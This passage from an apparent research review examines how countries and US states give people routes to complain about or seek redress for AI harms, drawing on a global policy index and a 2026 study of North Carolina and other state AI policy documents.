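| Middle East | 50% | 22 |
| Africa | 33% | 21 |
| Asia and Oceania | 30% | 23 |
| South and Central America | 21% | 15 |
| Caribbean | 13% | 8 |
| All countries | 43% | 28 |

Some countries with few resources have written strong rights into law. Kyrgyzstan lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or court, and Ethiopia lets them contest decisions made entirely by computer.

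Europe leads partly because the researchers counted the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR as binding rules on redress for EU countries. But the AI Act does not oblige a regulator to decide a complaint. The GDPR gives complainants much stronger rights, but it can be hard to enforce abroad, as Clearview's unpaid fines show. The index's evidence ends in September 2025, so it does not reflect the EU's later decision to postpone the rules on high-risk systems.

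Across all topics, Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were implementing their rules in only 55% of cases. That figure may overstate progress, because the most common activity was training courses and workshops, which 70 countries held. These may help officials understand AI, but they don't give harmed people anywhere to complain. Fewer than 30 countries had set up an independent oversight body.

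The index also covers cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, which is close to the organiser's problem. Only 47 countries have rules or policies on it, and Adams and colleagues found that these rarely provide a remedy for communities that AI systems misrepresent. This supports the conclusion from the legal texts that insults to a whole community are among the hardest harms to pursue through a formal channel. However, the index does not measure how many people obtained redress or assess companies.

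### Harms and complaint routes in US state policy

Official documents can describe a harm in detail without specifying where to report it. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined 49 AI policy documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina's government on AI. They used language models to help code the documents, and people checked the results. For each policy, they asked who is affected, what harm the policy tracks, where a person can complain, and who can correct the problem.

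The documents answered the first two questions more fully than the last two. California's report, for example, warned of algorithmic errors in housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The documents generally gave less detail about how to complain, enforce a rule or get a mistake corrected.

In North Carolina, the remedy depends on who caused the harm. Making AI-generated sexual images of identifiable children is a serious crime there, and people shown in realistic fake sexual images can sue and ask a court to order the images destroyed. But if an AI tool affects someone's benefits claim, that person has no specific right to challenge the tool's role. State agencies are supposed to notify people affected by AI, but the policy requiring this also says nobody can enforce it against the state. Claimants can use the ordinary benefits appeal, but if nobody tells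 them about the AI, they have little reason to question it.

Gaikwad and colleagues attribute this partly to what each branch of government can do alone. The governor could order agencies to list their AI systems, but only the legislature could give people a right to sue. A complaints office also needs staff and legal authority, while an existing office can compile a list. One council member told them, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." The state plans to introduce a public feedback mechanism in December 2026 to measure opinion and improve tools, but the plan does not commit the state to deciding individual complaints.

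The pattern is consistent with the other evidence on intimate images, for which both the US and the EU have clearer remedies than for demeaning text. It also fits the first factor in the 43-case study, because a fake nude usually has an identifiable victim and someone who chose to make it.

The study is a weaker guide to people's rights across the United States because it includes 31 documents from North Carolina but only one report from each of the other 18 states, and it mainly concerns AI that governments use themselves. Task forces wrote many of those reports to describe problems and suggest policies, so it is not surprising that they contain few complaint procedures.

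Such a sample can miss significant legal changes. The study's collection includes a task force report from Colorado, but not the state's May 2026 law with the right to human review. Gaikwad and colleagues discuss that law separately. The California report dates from 2023, two years before the state's employment rules made it easier to bring a discrimination claim against the developer of a hiring tool.
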